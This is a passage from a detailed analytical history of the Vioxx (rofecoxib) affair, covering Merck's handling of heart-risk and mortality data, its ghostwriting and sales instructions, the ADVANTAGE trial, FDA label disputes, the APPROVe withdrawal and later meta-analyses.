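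Schnitzer is right that researchers need fixed cut-offs, because otherwise a company could stop counting when its drug looked best. But the authors could still have reported the heart attacks up to the cut-off and added a sentence about the three that followed. Using two dates also meant counting the drug's main benefit for longer than its main harm. Schnitzer remembered a gap of about two weeks, but it was probably longer. The journal estimated that the Vioxx group accumulated another 383 patient-years after the heart cut-off, which comes to at least five weeks for each of its 4,047 patients.

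He is mostly right about four and five, too. The missing events mattered more for the article's second claim, that the risk differed between patients who should have been taking aspirin for their hearts and everyone else. All eight heart attacks among the patients who needed aspirin were on Vioxx. Among the others, the published count was nine on Vioxx and four on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02). Adding the three missing heart attacks makes it 12 and four, a relative risk of 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78). Neither result is statistically significant, so the full count doesn't prove that Vioxx endangered the patients who didn't need aspirin, about 96% of the trial. But the published interval ran up to 10, so it wasn't good evidence that they were safe either.

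The editors reaffirmed their concern in 2006. They told Pharmaceutical Executive that the article should have given stomach and cardiovascular harms roughly equal space, with tables for both. This criticism is stronger than the one about the cut-off, but it also applies to the editors, who had accepted an article with almost no cardiovascular data. James Wright, a critic of the drug whom law firms had hired as an expert in the Vioxx litigation, told CMAJ that the journal should have reacted in February 2001.

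### Two analyses in 2001

VIGOR had no placebo group, so Mukherjee and colleagues, cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic, used the placebo patients from the four aspirin trials that Sanmuganathan and colleagues had combined. These 23,407 people had heart attacks at a rate of 0.52% a year. The rate was 0.74% on Vioxx in VIGOR and 0.80% on Celebrex in its own large trial. Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that both drugs might promote clots and called for a trial to find out.

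They acknowledged that comparing patients across trials is always problematic and that rheumatoid arthritis raises the risk of heart attack. The same method also gives Merck some support. The naproxen patients had four heart attacks in 2,699 patient-years, a rate of 0.15%. This was far lower than the rate among placebo patients in the aspirin trials, which fits the naproxen explanation. But most people in the aspirin trials were men and most VIGOR patients were women, who have fewer heart attacks at the same age, so the comparison could not show which explanation was right. A commentary from Relias Media, *COX-2 Inhibitors and Cardiovascular Disease*, found no reason to change how doctors used the drugs.

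Merck's answer appeared in November 2001. Konstam, Weir, Reicin and colleagues (2001), in *Cardiovascular thrombotic events in controlled, clinical trials of rofecoxib*, pooled 23 trials with more than 28,000 patients. Five of the authors worked for Merck. They counted heart attacks, strokes, and deaths from cardiovascular or unknown causes, and compared Vioxx with each alternative:

| Vioxx compared with | Relative risk (95% interval) |
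|---|---|
| Placebo | 0.84 (0.51 to 1.38) |
| NSAIDs other than naproxen | 0.79 (0.40 to 1.55) |
| Naproxen | 1.69 (1.07 to 2.69) |

This was the best evidence Merck ever had for the naproxen explanation. If Vioxx caused heart attacks, it should have looked worse than placebo, but here it looked slightly better. The authors concluded that naproxen's effect on platelets probably explained the difference between Vioxx and naproxen.

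The result is weaker than it looks, however. The interval for the placebo comparison leaves room for a 38% increase in risk. Counting strokes and deaths of unknown cause along with heart attacks can also hide an increase in heart attacks alone, and VIGOR had found hardly any difference in strokes. Dividing 0.84 by 1.69 gives a rough estimate of naproxen against placebo, about 0.50. So if the pooled figures are right, naproxen cuts these events in half, while Sanmuganathan and colleagues found that aspirin cuts cardiovascular events by only about 15%. (The interval around the 0.50 is very wide, from about 0.25 to 0.98.)

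Marvin Konstam and Matthew Weir, two academics among the authors, argued in *Current perspective on the cardiovascular effects of coxibs* that the existing data didn't support a meaningful clotting danger. But they asked for more placebo-controlled trials in patients at high and low risk, and their critics at the Cleveland Clinic wanted much the same.

The placebo comparison included two trials in elderly people with Alzheimer's disease or memory problems. By the time the article appeared, Merck had known for seven months that more of the patients on Vioxx than on placebo were dying in those trials.

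### Counting the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials

Merck hoped that an anti-inflammatory drug might slow or prevent Alzheimer's disease. Protocol 091 tested 25 mg of Vioxx against placebo for a year in 692 patients who already had the disease. Protocol 078 made the same comparison in 1,457 people over 65 with mild memory problems. Merck planned that trial for two years and extended it to four. Both trials used half the VIGOR dose, and because the comparison was with placebo, naproxen could not explain any difference between the groups.

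Psaty and Kronmal, in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (2008), reconstructed what happened from documents Merck handed over in lawsuits. On 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician summarized the deaths so far by intention-to-treat, the method in the trials' plan for analysing safety. The summary showed 34 deaths on Vioxx and 12 on placebo, a hazard ratio of 2.99 (1.55 to 5.77). In July, Merck sent the FDA a safety report whose figures came to 29 deaths on Vioxx and 17 on placebo, and wrote in it that a review of the deaths did "not identify a specific increased risk".

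Psaty and Kronmal describe the July figures as an on-treatment analysis, but their table shows that Merck counted deaths over a different period in each trial, and both choices narrowed the gap in deaths between Vioxx and placebo. For protocol 078, Merck counted deaths during treatment and up to 14 days afterwards, which removed six deaths on Vioxx and none on placebo. For protocol 091, it extended the count to three months after the trial ended, which added one death on Vioxx and five on placebo.

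The next table shows the results a consistent rule would have given. The last two rows recombine Merck's own figures, with the on-treatment deaths for protocol 091 taken from the article Merck published in 2004. All the relative risks use the simple formula from the invented trial at the start, so the first differs a little from the statistician's hazard ratio.

| Counting rule | Protocol 091, Vioxx and placebo | Protocol 078, Vioxx and placebo | Total | Relative risk (95% interval) |
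|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention-to-treat, April 2001 | 13 and 3 | 21 and 9 | 34 and 12 | 2.86 (1.49 to 5.49) |
| Report to the FDA, July 2001 | 14 and 8 | 15 and 9 | 29 and 17 | 1.72 (0.95 to 3.11) |
| On-treatment in both trials | 9 and 2 | 15 and 9 | 24 and 11 | 2.20 (1.08 to 4.46) |
| Longer window in both trials | 14 and 8 | 21 and 9 | 35 and 17 | 2.08 (1.17 to 3.68) |

Only the mixture of counting methods that Merck sent to the FDA gives a result that isn't statistically significant. This doesn't prove that anyone chose the mixture for that reason, and the report apparently contained other tallies. But the legitimate reasons for on-treatment counting do little to justify the mixture, because on-treatment counting in both trials would also have shown an excess of deaths.

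### The FDA's question and Merck's answer

The FDA noticed the excess deaths in protocol 091 anyway and wrote to Merck about them on 5 December 2001, giving a p-value of 0.026. (If Vioxx had no effect on deaths, a difference at least that large would arise about 26 times in 1,000.) The totals of 14 and 8 deaths would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the reviewers must have found a different count. They asked whether the safety monitoring board and the ethics committees knew about the deaths and had commented on the ethics of continuing protocol 078.

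Merck replied that these were "small numeric differences" and "most consistent with chance fluctuations". It also disclosed that protocol 078 had no monitoring board. Merck had not given the mortality data to the ethics committees at the trial's sites, because its research division did not believe anyone had identified a safety issue. The staff running the trial still didn't know which patients were on Vioxx, and Merck did not see a problem clear enough to justify telling them.

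The answer about chance is hard to reconcile with the data Merck already had. For a meeting on 6 November, a month before the FDA wrote, Merck staff had circulated slides that combined the deaths from 078, 091 and a third, shorter Alzheimer's trial. The relative risk of death was 2.56 by intention-to-treat (p = 0.001) and 2.43 on treatment (p = 0.015). Any trial of elderly patients would be expected to check deaths, so a p-value of 0.001 is harder to attribute to luck here than it would be for one of dozens of side effects tested.

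Merck had some reasons to doubt that Vioxx caused the extra deaths. Its March 2000 review of the two trials had found no excess of cardiovascular events, so the excess deaths had no obvious cause. In the complete data, which Kronmal analysed later, 57 patients on Vioxx and 29 on placebo had died. Heart disease accounted for 21 and 6 of these deaths, cancer for 12 and 11, and various other causes for the remaining 24 and 12. Nearly half of the excess therefore had no obvious link to the heart. Of the patients who died in protocol 078, 11 on Vioxx and one on placebo had stopped taking their pills more than 48 weeks earlier, and it is hard to see how Vioxx could have caused deaths that late.

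These are reasons to be unsure whether Vioxx caused the deaths, but they don't justify telling the FDA that chance was the best explanation without mentioning the statistician's result. They also don't explain why Merck kept the numbers from the ethics committees, whose job was to protect the patients. Merck's reasoning was close to circular, because outsiders would see the data only if there was a safety issue, and Merck alone decided whether there was one.

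Protocol 078 went on for about two more years. In 2002 Merck asked the participants to consent again so it could extend the trial. Another 20 people on Vioxx and 12 on placebo died during the additional follow-up, a difference that on its own could easily be chance. Patients on Vioxx were also more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, the condition Merck had hoped to prevent, with a hazard ratio of 1.46 (1.09 to 1.94). Psaty and Kronmal believe a monitoring board would have stopped the trial early. Merck gave the FDA the intention-to-treat deaths in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment.

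Plaintiffs' lawyers paid Richard Kronmal as an expert witness from 2005 to 2007, which gave him access to the documents, and he was still involved in Vioxx cases when the paper came out. Neither he nor Bruce Psaty took money from the lawyers for writing it. Readers have to rely on Kronmal's classification of the later deaths and, to some extent, his choice of documents, but the most damaging numbers came from Merck's own statistician.

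### What doctors read, and who wrote it

The articles on the two trials appeared in 2004 and 2005. Both gave numbers of deaths, but neither included a statistical test of them, and both concluded that patients had generally tolerated Vioxx well. The 2004 article described all the deaths it reported, nine on Vioxx and two on placebo, as "non-drug related". It omitted any deaths that occurred more than 14 days after the last dose. Other companies also reported results incompletely. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, found selective or missing reports of results in research on 40 conditions.

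The 2005 article listed 11 authors, and readers could see from the list that eight worked for Merck. For other articles, readers could not tell who had done the writing. Ross, Hill and colleagues (2008), in *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib*, found about 250 litigation documents relevant to this question. Some described how Merck employees or commercial medical writers prepared a manuscript before Merck recruited a university researcher as an author, often listed first. For review articles, which summarize a body of research for doctors, Merck's marketing staff sometimes planned the article and paid a company to draft it. The recruited academic was often the only named author.

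They also checked the disclosures in 96 published articles on Vioxx. Of the 24 reports of clinical trials, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support. Only 36 of the 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or whether the author had received money from the company.

The researchers had worked as paid consultants for people suing Merck, and they could see only the documents that the lawsuits had produced. They could show that the practice existed, but not what share of the 96 articles came about this way. A draft and a letter of invitation can't show how much an academic later contributed, and some may have checked the data and rewritten the text. The researchers also did not test whether the articles were accurate.

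## Selling Vioxx after the warning, 2000 to 2002

More than 3,000 Merck sales representatives also promoted Vioxx in doctors' offices and hospitals. Their instructions became public through *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a memorandum for the Democratic members of the House Committee on Government Reform. The staff of Henry Waxman, the committee's senior Democrat, compiled it from over 20,000 pages that Merck supplied at the committee's request. The memorandum is a critic's selection, and instructions can't prove what representatives said to doctors. Waxman also had no documents from other drug companies, so he could not tell whether Merck's methods were unusual. But he quotes the instructions with their dates, so readers can compare them with what Merck knew at the time.

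### From new evidence to sales instructions

Soon after Merck announced VIGOR's results, doctors began asking representatives whether Vioxx could cause heart attacks. Merck responded to that question, and to each later round of bad news, with a bulletin or voicemail to the sales force:

| New evidence | Merck's instruction |
|---|---|
| 27 March 2000: Merck announces VIGOR's results | 28 April: answer questions about the heart with a new pamphlet, the Cardiovascular Card |
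| 8 February 2001: outside experts advising the FDA conclude that doctors should know about VIGOR's heart results | 9 February: do not bring up the meeting or VIGOR; if a doctor asks, say "I cannot discuss the study with you" and use the card |
| 22 May 2001: the *New York Times* reports on the heart risk | 23 May: do not bring up VIGOR or the press reports; if a doctor has questions, read out the card's death rates |
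| 22 August 2001: Mukherjee and colleagues publish their analysis | 21 August: stay confident about the drug's safety; use the card if a doctor asks |

A July 2000 memo to Merck's vice presidents set the broader strategy, which was for the sales force to stop defending Vioxx and start promoting its pain relief. This was an odd choice on the merits, since Vioxx relieved pain no better than older drugs, but it moved the conversation away from safety. Merck called doctors' worries "obstacles" and trained representatives to overcome them. Project Offense, a campaign that began in the fall of 2001, gave representatives a script for doctors worried about heart attacks. They were to start with the differences between Vioxx and aspirin, go through the whole card, and then offer to show the doctor new data on pain relief.

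Nine days after the VIGOR announcement, Merck circulated a sales bonus plan that offered $2,000 when Vioxx reached 51% of the market, and again at 55% and 61%. Merck also bought pharmacy data on what each doctor prescribed and graded doctors from D to A+ on how much they favoured its products. A representative who volunteered VIGOR's heart results would have disobeyed the company and probably earned less, although sales bonuses are ordinary and this plan didn't reward anyone for lying.

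At least one outside lecturer came under pressure too. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford rheumatologist who gave Merck-sponsored talks, described his experience in testimony printed in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck and Vioxx* (2004). He repeatedly asked Merck for more data from VIGOR. When he didn't get it, he added a slide to his talks showing a man hiding under a blanket, to represent the missing data. Singh said he was then warned that a Merck senior vice president could make life "very difficult" for him. He said the executive also complained about him to his superiors at Stanford. The threats stopped at once after a colleague protested to Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, and Singh testified that Merck had answered his requests promptly ever since.

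### The Cardiovascular Card

The card's most striking panel compared death rates on Vioxx and older NSAIDs. The overall rates were 0.1 and 1.1, and the rates from cardiovascular causes were 0.1 and 0.8. A doctor who took these figures at face value would conclude that patients on Vioxx were one-eleventh as likely to die.

The numbers came from trials in osteoarthritis patients that Merck had run before the FDA approved the drug. Even if Merck had added everything up correctly, those trials could not answer a question about VIGOR:

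- Fewer than 300 of their patients had taken 50 mg a day, the VIGOR dose, for six months or more. About 4,000 people took that dose in VIGOR.
- Patients in the Vioxx groups took the drug for an average of only five and a half months.
- The trials measured pain relief, and no outside panel had judged which illnesses were heart attacks or strokes, as one did in VIGOR.
- They used different doses, patients and comparison drugs. The FDA had objected to pooling them as early as 1999.

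The card also left out the number of deaths. Its death rates are presumably per 100 patient-years, like its other figures. It claimed 3,595 patient-years on Vioxx, so a death rate of 0.1 would mean two to five deaths. But Waxman found that Merck's own earlier summary of the data described 3,595 patients, not patient-years, treated for five and a half months on average. That is only about 1,650 patient-years, or one or two deaths, which is so few that the comparison is close to meaningless. The card also listed a death rate of zero on placebo, which, by the reasoning that made Vioxx 11 times safer than older painkillers, would imply that placebo was infinitely safer than Vioxx.

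The card did not mention VIGOR, in which the death rates on the two drugs were almost the same. If Vioxx cut deaths to one-eleventh, a trial with 8,000 patients should have shown it.

The pre-approval trials could also be read as evidence of harm. Bruce Psaty told the Senate Finance Committee that the FDA's medical reviewer had looked at the six-week trials and found heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 12 of 1,631 patients on Vioxx and 1 of 412 on placebo. That is a relative risk of 3, but the simple formula gives a confidence interval from 0.4 to 23, so the evidence is very weak. The reviewer sensibly concluded that only a larger body of data could settle the matter. One of the FDA's medical reviewers later told Waxman's staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors death rates from these trials.

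Merck might reply that if naproxen explained the VIGOR result, trials against placebo and other painkillers were the right ones to show doctors. That argument would justify telling doctors that earlier, smaller trials had found no clear excess of heart attacks, but not suggesting that Vioxx saved lives.

### Merck's answer

Merck said its representatives could not discuss VIGOR because they had to keep to the approved label, which did not include it. The company said doctors with questions should write to its medical services department.

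This argument has some merit. A company's promotion does have to be consistent with the label, and the ban on raising VIGOR also kept representatives from promoting its good results for the stomach. Merck also did not hide the trial altogether. Waxman gave the company credit for doing the research and publishing it at the hearing where he presented the memorandum. The hearing was printed as the House Government Reform Committee's *Risk and Responsibility* (2005).

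But Merck didn't apply the rule to its own card, which used data that were not in the label either. Merck asked the FDA to add the data in early 2002, and the agency refused. According to Waxman, FDA regulations also allowed representatives to discuss safety evidence that was not in the label. John Jenkins, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, rebuked Merck for avoiding some of the heart data in sales visits, as reported in The Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Promotions, Labeling Revisions Are Focus Of Drug Safety Hearing* (2005).

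Writing to Merck's medical department only partly solved the problem. Its replies discussed VIGOR, but they began with the same data as the card. One letter from March 2001 reproduced the table of death rates but left out the placebo column, the comparison that made Vioxx look worse.

### ADVANTAGE, a trial with a sales purpose

Merck's marketing staff were also involved in clinical research. The ADVANTAGE trial compared Vioxx with naproxen in 5,557 osteoarthritis patients for 12 weeks. Its stated purpose was to learn how well primary care patients tolerated the two drugs. Der Arzneimittelbrief, a German drug bulletin, reports as the main result that 5.9% of patients on Vioxx and 8.1% on naproxen quit because of stomach or bowel side effects.

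Internally, Merck described ADVANTAGE's objectives differently. The first was to "accelerate uptake of VIOXX" among an important group of doctors, according to a passage quoted in a medical blog post, Respectful Insolence's *When clinical trials are designed by marketing* (2008). Most earlier trials had used specialists, but primary care doctors wrote about 60% of prescriptions in this market, so ADVANTAGE recruited them as investigators. According to NEJM Clinician, there were 600, and after the drug's approval Merck tracked how many prescriptions they wrote for Vioxx and for a competitor. With 600 investigators, the trial averaged about nine patients each, compared with about 27 per centre in VIGOR. Having so few patients per investigator makes a trial harder to run, but it introduces more doctors to the product.

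In *The ADVANTAGE seeding trial* (2008), Hill, Ross and colleagues concluded from Merck's documents that ADVANTAGE was a seeding trial, a study that appears to answer a scientific question but mainly exists to promote a product. They found that Merck's marketing division had designed the trial and handled its data, and that Merck had hidden this from the patients, investigators and ethics committees. Hill and Ross had also worked on the study of Merck's ghostwriting, and both studies drew on documents from lawsuits. The ADVANTAGE paper acknowledges that such documents give an incomplete picture.

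Merck denied that ADVANTAGE was a seeding study and called it a randomized, double-blind trial with a legitimate scientific purpose (The Pink Sheet's *Merck denys Vioxx seeding study claims*). The same article quotes an internal email whose writer said the trial "may be a seeding study" but proposed not calling it one. Merck also said that its marketing department had not run the trial (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Merck faces another round of criticism*, 2008). In the Inquirer article, the editor of the journal that published the results in 2003 said Merck had never told him that marketing was behind the trial.

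ADVANTAGE could have been a seeding trial even if Merck described its design accurately. Random assignment gives a fair comparison whatever the sponsor's motive. The stronger objection concerns consent, because people accept a trial's risks partly because they believe its main purpose is to learn something. ADVANTAGE also produced evidence that Merck's marketers can't have wanted. In February 2001, the FDA's reviewers told the advisory committee that the trial showed a trend toward more heart attacks on Vioxx than on naproxen.

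### The FDA's warning letter

On 17 September 2001 the FDA sent Gilmartin an eight-page warning letter. BioCentury's *FDA warns Merck on Vioxx promotion* (2001) quotes the letter's central charge, that Merck's campaign "minimizes the potentially serious cardiovascular findings" of VIGOR. In a May press release, Merck had again claimed a "favorable cardiovascular safety profile", which the FDA called "simply incomprehensible" in light of VIGOR. The consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills reports that the letter also cited two instances of representatives making false or misleading statements about VIGOR at pharmacists' meetings in June. These two instances add evidence of what representatives said, whereas Waxman's evidence covers only what Merck told them to say.

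The FDA objected that Merck presented the naproxen explanation as settled when "the situation is not at all clear", according to California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about 'Misleading' Arthritis Drug Ads*. The agency didn't claim to know that Vioxx caused heart attacks. It told Merck to stop the misleading promotion and send a correction to the health professionals it had reached. The letter also criticised talks that a Merck consultant had given in 2000. Merck replied that these talks broke company policy and that it no longer used the speaker. It also wrote to the doctors who had attended. Project Offense, whose script included the card, began that same fall.

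### Fourteen months to change a label

Merck asked for a new label in June 2000, mainly to add VIGOR's favorable stomach results. The advisory committee met in February 2001, and the FDA approved the new label on 11 April 2002. Waxman attributes the delay partly to the FDA, which needed the committee meeting and extra analyses, and partly to Merck, which resisted the agency's proposals for about six months.

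A draft dated 15 October 2001 records what the FDA first wanted. It would have warned doctors to use Vioxx with caution in patients at risk of clotting events, such as those who had already had a heart attack. It said that the risk of heart attack in VIGOR was five times as high on Vioxx as on naproxen. It added that a smaller, shorter trial at 25 mg had produced a consistent result. (This was probably ADVANTAGE.) Merck wanted VIGOR's heart results to go under "Precautions", a less prominent section than "Warnings". The two sides also disagreed about what other evidence to include:

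| Issue | FDA's proposal | Merck's position | Label of April 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to put VIGOR's heart results | Warnings | Precautions | Precautions |
| Heart data from two unfinished Alzheimer's trials | Wait for the final results | Include | Included |
| Graph of VIGOR's heart risk over time | Include | Leave out | Omitted |
| Pooled trials from before approval, as on the card | Leave out | Include | Omitted |

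Merck got what it wanted on three of the four. The FDA wanted the graph to show the risk growing with longer use, which could have mattered to doctors whose patients took Vioxx for a long time. The label reported that the Alzheimer's trials showed no increase in cardiovascular events, but Singh complained that it left out the excess deaths in those trials.

The final label also stated that the significance of the heart findings from VIGOR and the two Alzheimer's trials "is unknown". Waxman thinks this sentence may have been the most important one to Merck, though he doesn't say who drafted it. Gilmartin later defended the label as even-handed in the PBS interview *Merck CEO Ray Gilmartin*, noting that it allowed for chance, a benefit from naproxen or a harm from Vioxx as explanations. "Unknown" was a fair description of the cause, but the cause made no difference to a doctor choosing between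 Vioxx and naproxen.

Merck soon used the sentence to help sell Vioxx. In September 2003, research that Merck had funded linked Vioxx to a higher risk of heart attack than Celebrex. Merck told its representatives not to bring up the research. If a doctor did, they were to point to the label and say that the significance of the heart findings was unknown, even though the label's sentence was about three other trials.

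### What a month of sales was worth

Merck advertised Vioxx heavily to patients during this period. Waxman said the company spent a total of over $300 million on consumer advertising and even more on its sales force. Senator Charles Grassley gave an advertising figure of $160 million, apparently for a single year. The best-known face of the campaign was the figure skater Dorothy Hamill, who told viewers of the talk show *Larry King Live* in August 2000 that Vioxx had given her a new life. Berman writes that Merck had scripted the appearance and that nobody mentioned heart attacks. He also writes that Hamill had rheumatoid arthritis, which the FDA had not yet approved Vioxx to treat. Merck's 2011 guilty plea concerned that unapproved use.

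Merck sold more than $2 billion worth of Vioxx in 2001, or about $170 million a month. At that rate, it sold about $2.3 billion worth between the advisory meeting and the new label, and about $1 billion during the six months of disputes over the label's wording.

Merck would have made most of those sales anyway, so the delay itself was worth much less. If a prompt, clear warning had cut sales by a tenth, each month without one brought Merck about $17 million in extra sales. But the delay also hurt Merck by postponing the stomach claims it wanted and approval for rheumatoid arthritis, both of which came with the April 2002 label. Merck therefore had reasons both to want a new label quickly and to keep the heart data out of the label's Warnings section.

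The label Merck finally accepted doesn't seem to have hurt sales much. They reached $2.5 billion in 2003. The label advised against long-term use of the 50 mg dose, but David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate Finance Committee that the change had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed high-dose Vioxx. A stronger warning might have worked better. Psaty pointed out that hormone replacement drugs received a boxed warning about cardiovascular risk after the Women's Health Initiative, and he saw no clear public health reason to treat Vioxx differently. Group Health Cooperative, a health plan where Psaty did much of his research, didn't need a warning. It reviewed the VIGOR data and decided not to put Vioxx on its list of approved drugs.

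## Withdrawal, court cases and the dispute over what could have been known, 2004 to 2016

VIGOR could not show whether Vioxx was worse for the heart than taking no drug, but a trial called APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx) finally did. It tested whether three years on the drug would stop bowel polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, from returning in people who had just had one removed. Between February 2000 and November 2001, doctors at 108 centres in 29 countries enrolled 2,586 patients. The trial randomly assigned 1,287 of them to 25 mg of Vioxx a day, half the VIGOR dose, and 1,299 to placebo. Merck also planned to use the trial to check the drug's heart safety, so outside panels judged every suspected clotting event.

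### The result and the withdrawal

In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) counted serious clotting events during treatment and for 14 days after the last pill. Forty-six patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had one. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years, a relative risk of 1.92 (confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). Vioxx added about seven events for every 1,000 people treated for a year (confidence interval two to 13). Heart attacks made up most of the difference, with 21 on Vioxx and nine on placebo. Ten people died in each group.

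The trial's safety monitoring board and its steering committee recommended stopping the trial about two months before its planned end. Marvin Konstam, a voting member of the board, had co-written Merck's 2001 pooled analysis and received consulting fees from the company. He was a poor choice for a board meant to be independent, although the board still recommended a step Merck can't have wanted.

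Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. By its own account, it acted within a week of learning the results and gave up sales of $2.5 billion a year. It could have tried to keep the drug on the market with a stronger warning. A similar polyp trial of Celebrex soon found 2.3 times as many cardiovascular events on the drug as on placebo, yet it was still on sale five years later, according to HealthDay's *Vioxx Problems Known Years Before Recall* (2009). Maarten Boers, a rheumatologist who had advised two of Merck's competitors, argued in a response to *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* that the evidence didn't justify withdrawal. He pointed out that most patients with arthritis would take another NSAID instead of Vioxx, so a comparison with placebo was a poor guide for them.

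Merck's speed in withdrawing the drug is some evidence of good faith, at least in 2004, but it has less bearing on what the company should have done in 2001.

### The claim that the risk began after 18 months

When Merck withdrew the drug, it told the public that the risk had increased only among patients who took Vioxx for more than 18 months. Bresalier and colleagues reported the same pattern:

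| Period | Events on Vioxx (per 100 patient-years) | Events on placebo (per 100 patient-years) | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0 to 18 | 22 (1.33) | 20 (1.13) | 1.18 (0.64 to 2.15) |
| Months 19 to 36 | 24 (1.71) | 6 (0.38) | 4.45 (1.77 to 13.32) |

NPR's *Data: Vioxx Heart Risks Began Earlier than Thought* (2006) explained that the claim was worth billions of dollars to Merck because many of the people suing the company had taken Vioxx for less than 18 months.

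There were several reasons to doubt it. The researchers chose the 18-month split after seeing the data, and the first row of the table is compatible with a doubling of the risk. The relative risk rose mainly because the placebo group's event rate fell by two thirds in the second half, while the rate on Vioxx went up by less than a third. The risk of a heart attack doesn't normally fall much as people get older, so much of the placebo group's improvement was probably luck. Comparing the Vioxx rate in each half of the trial with the average placebo rate of 0.78 gives relative risks of about 1.7 and 2.2, a much smaller change.

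Other evidence also weighed against the claim that Vioxx was harmless for the first 18 months. No patient in VIGOR took the drug for longer than 13 months, so if the claim were true, Vioxx could not have caused any of the extra heart attacks in that trial. In APPROVe itself, 17 patients on Vioxx and four on placebo developed heart failure or fluid in the lungs, and the difference began to appear after about five months. Kerr, Dunn and colleagues later reported on a trial in which patients took 25 mg of Vioxx or placebo for a median of only 7.4 months, in *Rofecoxib and Cardiovascular Adverse Events in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer*. The relative risk of a cardiovascular event with Vioxx was 2.66 (p = 0.04).

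In 2006 the journal corrected a statistical error in the article and removed the statements that the risk appeared only after 18 months. Bresalier and colleagues had supported that claim with a test of whether the relative risk changed during the trial, and had reported a p-value of 0.01. They wrote that the test used the logarithm of time, but the 0.01 came from a test that used ordinary time. The test they described gave 0.07, which is not statistically significant. A p-value of 0.07 doesn't show that the relative risk was constant, but it left Merck without firm statistical support for saying that it changed.

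In May 2006 Merck also sent the FDA a confidential report with new data on the APPROVe patients, including some from after they stopped treatment. NPR obtained the report and showed it to two outside experts. Curt Furberg, a specialist in clinical trials, said the risk now appeared to be present from the start and to grow gradually. The cardiologist Steven Nissen said it had never made biological sense that a drug would do nothing for 18 months and then suddenly cause heart attacks. Merck replied that the new data "do not establish" an earlier risk. That may have been true, but the data also didn't rule out an earlier risk, and patients who had taken the drug for six months needed to know that.

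Baron, Sandler and colleagues published the final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, in 2008. Merck paid for it through a contract with the University of Wisconsin. HealthDay reported that the researchers had cardiovascular follow-up for 84% of the patients, and found that 59 on Vioxx and 34 on placebo had a heart attack or stroke, or died of cardiovascular or unknown causes. The relative risk stayed broadly the same over time.

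Furberg and Nissen also believed that the danger lasted for at least a year after patients stopped taking Vioxx and was almost as large as during treatment. The evidence for this is weaker. During treatment, 34 patients in the Vioxx group and 18 in the placebo group had had events of the same kind. The longer follow-up added 25 and 16, most of them presumably after treatment had stopped. By the simple formula, the relative risk for these added patients is about 1.6, with an interval from 0.85 to 2.9. Some lasting harm is plausible, but the difference could also be due to chance.

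### When the risk became visible

In November 2004 Raymond Gilmartin, Merck's chief executive, told a Senate committee that earlier trials had found no difference in heart risk between Vioxx and placebo. To test whether Merck could have known otherwise, two groups of researchers combined the trial results in the order they became available. This method, called cumulative meta-analysis, gives a new estimate of the risk each time a trial is added.

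In *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004) combined 18 trials of Vioxx in patients with arthritis or back pain. Their main outcome was heart attacks (figures in the table), and they found no clear increase in strokes or cardiovascular deaths. In 2009, Joseph Ross, who had led the study of Merck's ghostwriting, and his colleagues published a combined analysis of 30 placebo-controlled trials with 20,152 patients. They counted clotting events together with deaths from any cause.

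| Results available by | Analysis | Vioxx compared with | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | Jüni and colleagues | Placebo or another NSAID | 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33) |
| December 2000 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | 2.18 (0.93 to 5.81) |
| June 2001 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | 1.35 (1.00 to 1.96) |
| End of 2001 | Jüni and colleagues | Placebo or another NSAID | 2.24 (1.24 to 4.02) |
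| April 2002 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | 1.39 (1.07 to 1.80) |
| September 2004 | Ross and colleagues | Placebo | 1.43 (1.16 to 1.76) |

The risk was visible by the end of 2000 in the first analysis. In the second, it reached borderline statistical significance in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal. Jüni and colleagues concluded that Merck should have withdrawn Vioxx several years earlier.

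But their result depends heavily on VIGOR. The trials pooled before VIGOR contained 16 heart attacks and showed no sign of a difference (p = 0.855). VIGOR added 24 more and lowered the p-value to 0.07, and smaller trials then brought it below 0.05. So Merck could argue, as it usually did, that naproxen had protected the comparison group. The results by comparison drug look consistent with that argument, with a relative risk of 2.93 (1.36 to 6.33) against naproxen and only 1.04 (0.34 to 3.12) against placebo.

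Jüni and colleagues replied that the differences between the comparison groups could easily be chance (p = 0.41), and that observational studies suggested naproxen prevented only about 14% of heart attacks. They also noticed that the studies Merck had funded reported more protection from naproxen than the others did. Adjusting the naproxen comparison for a 14% reduction still leaves a relative risk of about 2.5 (1.2 to 5.4). But if naproxen protects as well as aspirin, the relative risk is about 2.1 (just under 1 to 4.4). The case for a clear danger in 2000 therefore depends on a reasonable assumption about naproxen that nobody had tested properly.

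Ross and colleagues avoided this problem by using only placebo-controlled trials. Merck responded that they had "used unreliable methods and reached incorrect conclusions", according to HealthDay. There are some fair objections to the analysis:

- The outcome includes deaths from any cause, and so takes in the excess deaths in the Alzheimer's trials, many of which had no obvious connection with the heart.
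- It relies on the diagnoses of the doctors in each trial instead of those of the outside specialists.
- Checking the total again each time new data arrive makes a false alarm more likely, and the June 2001 interval only just reaches 1.

Merck's pooled analysis of 2001, which counted fewer kinds of death, had found slightly fewer events on Vioxx than on placebo. So researchers could get opposite answers from overlapping data, depending on which events they counted. There was a case for either choice. Counting every death includes many irrelevant ones, but then nobody at the company has to decide which deaths are irrelevant.

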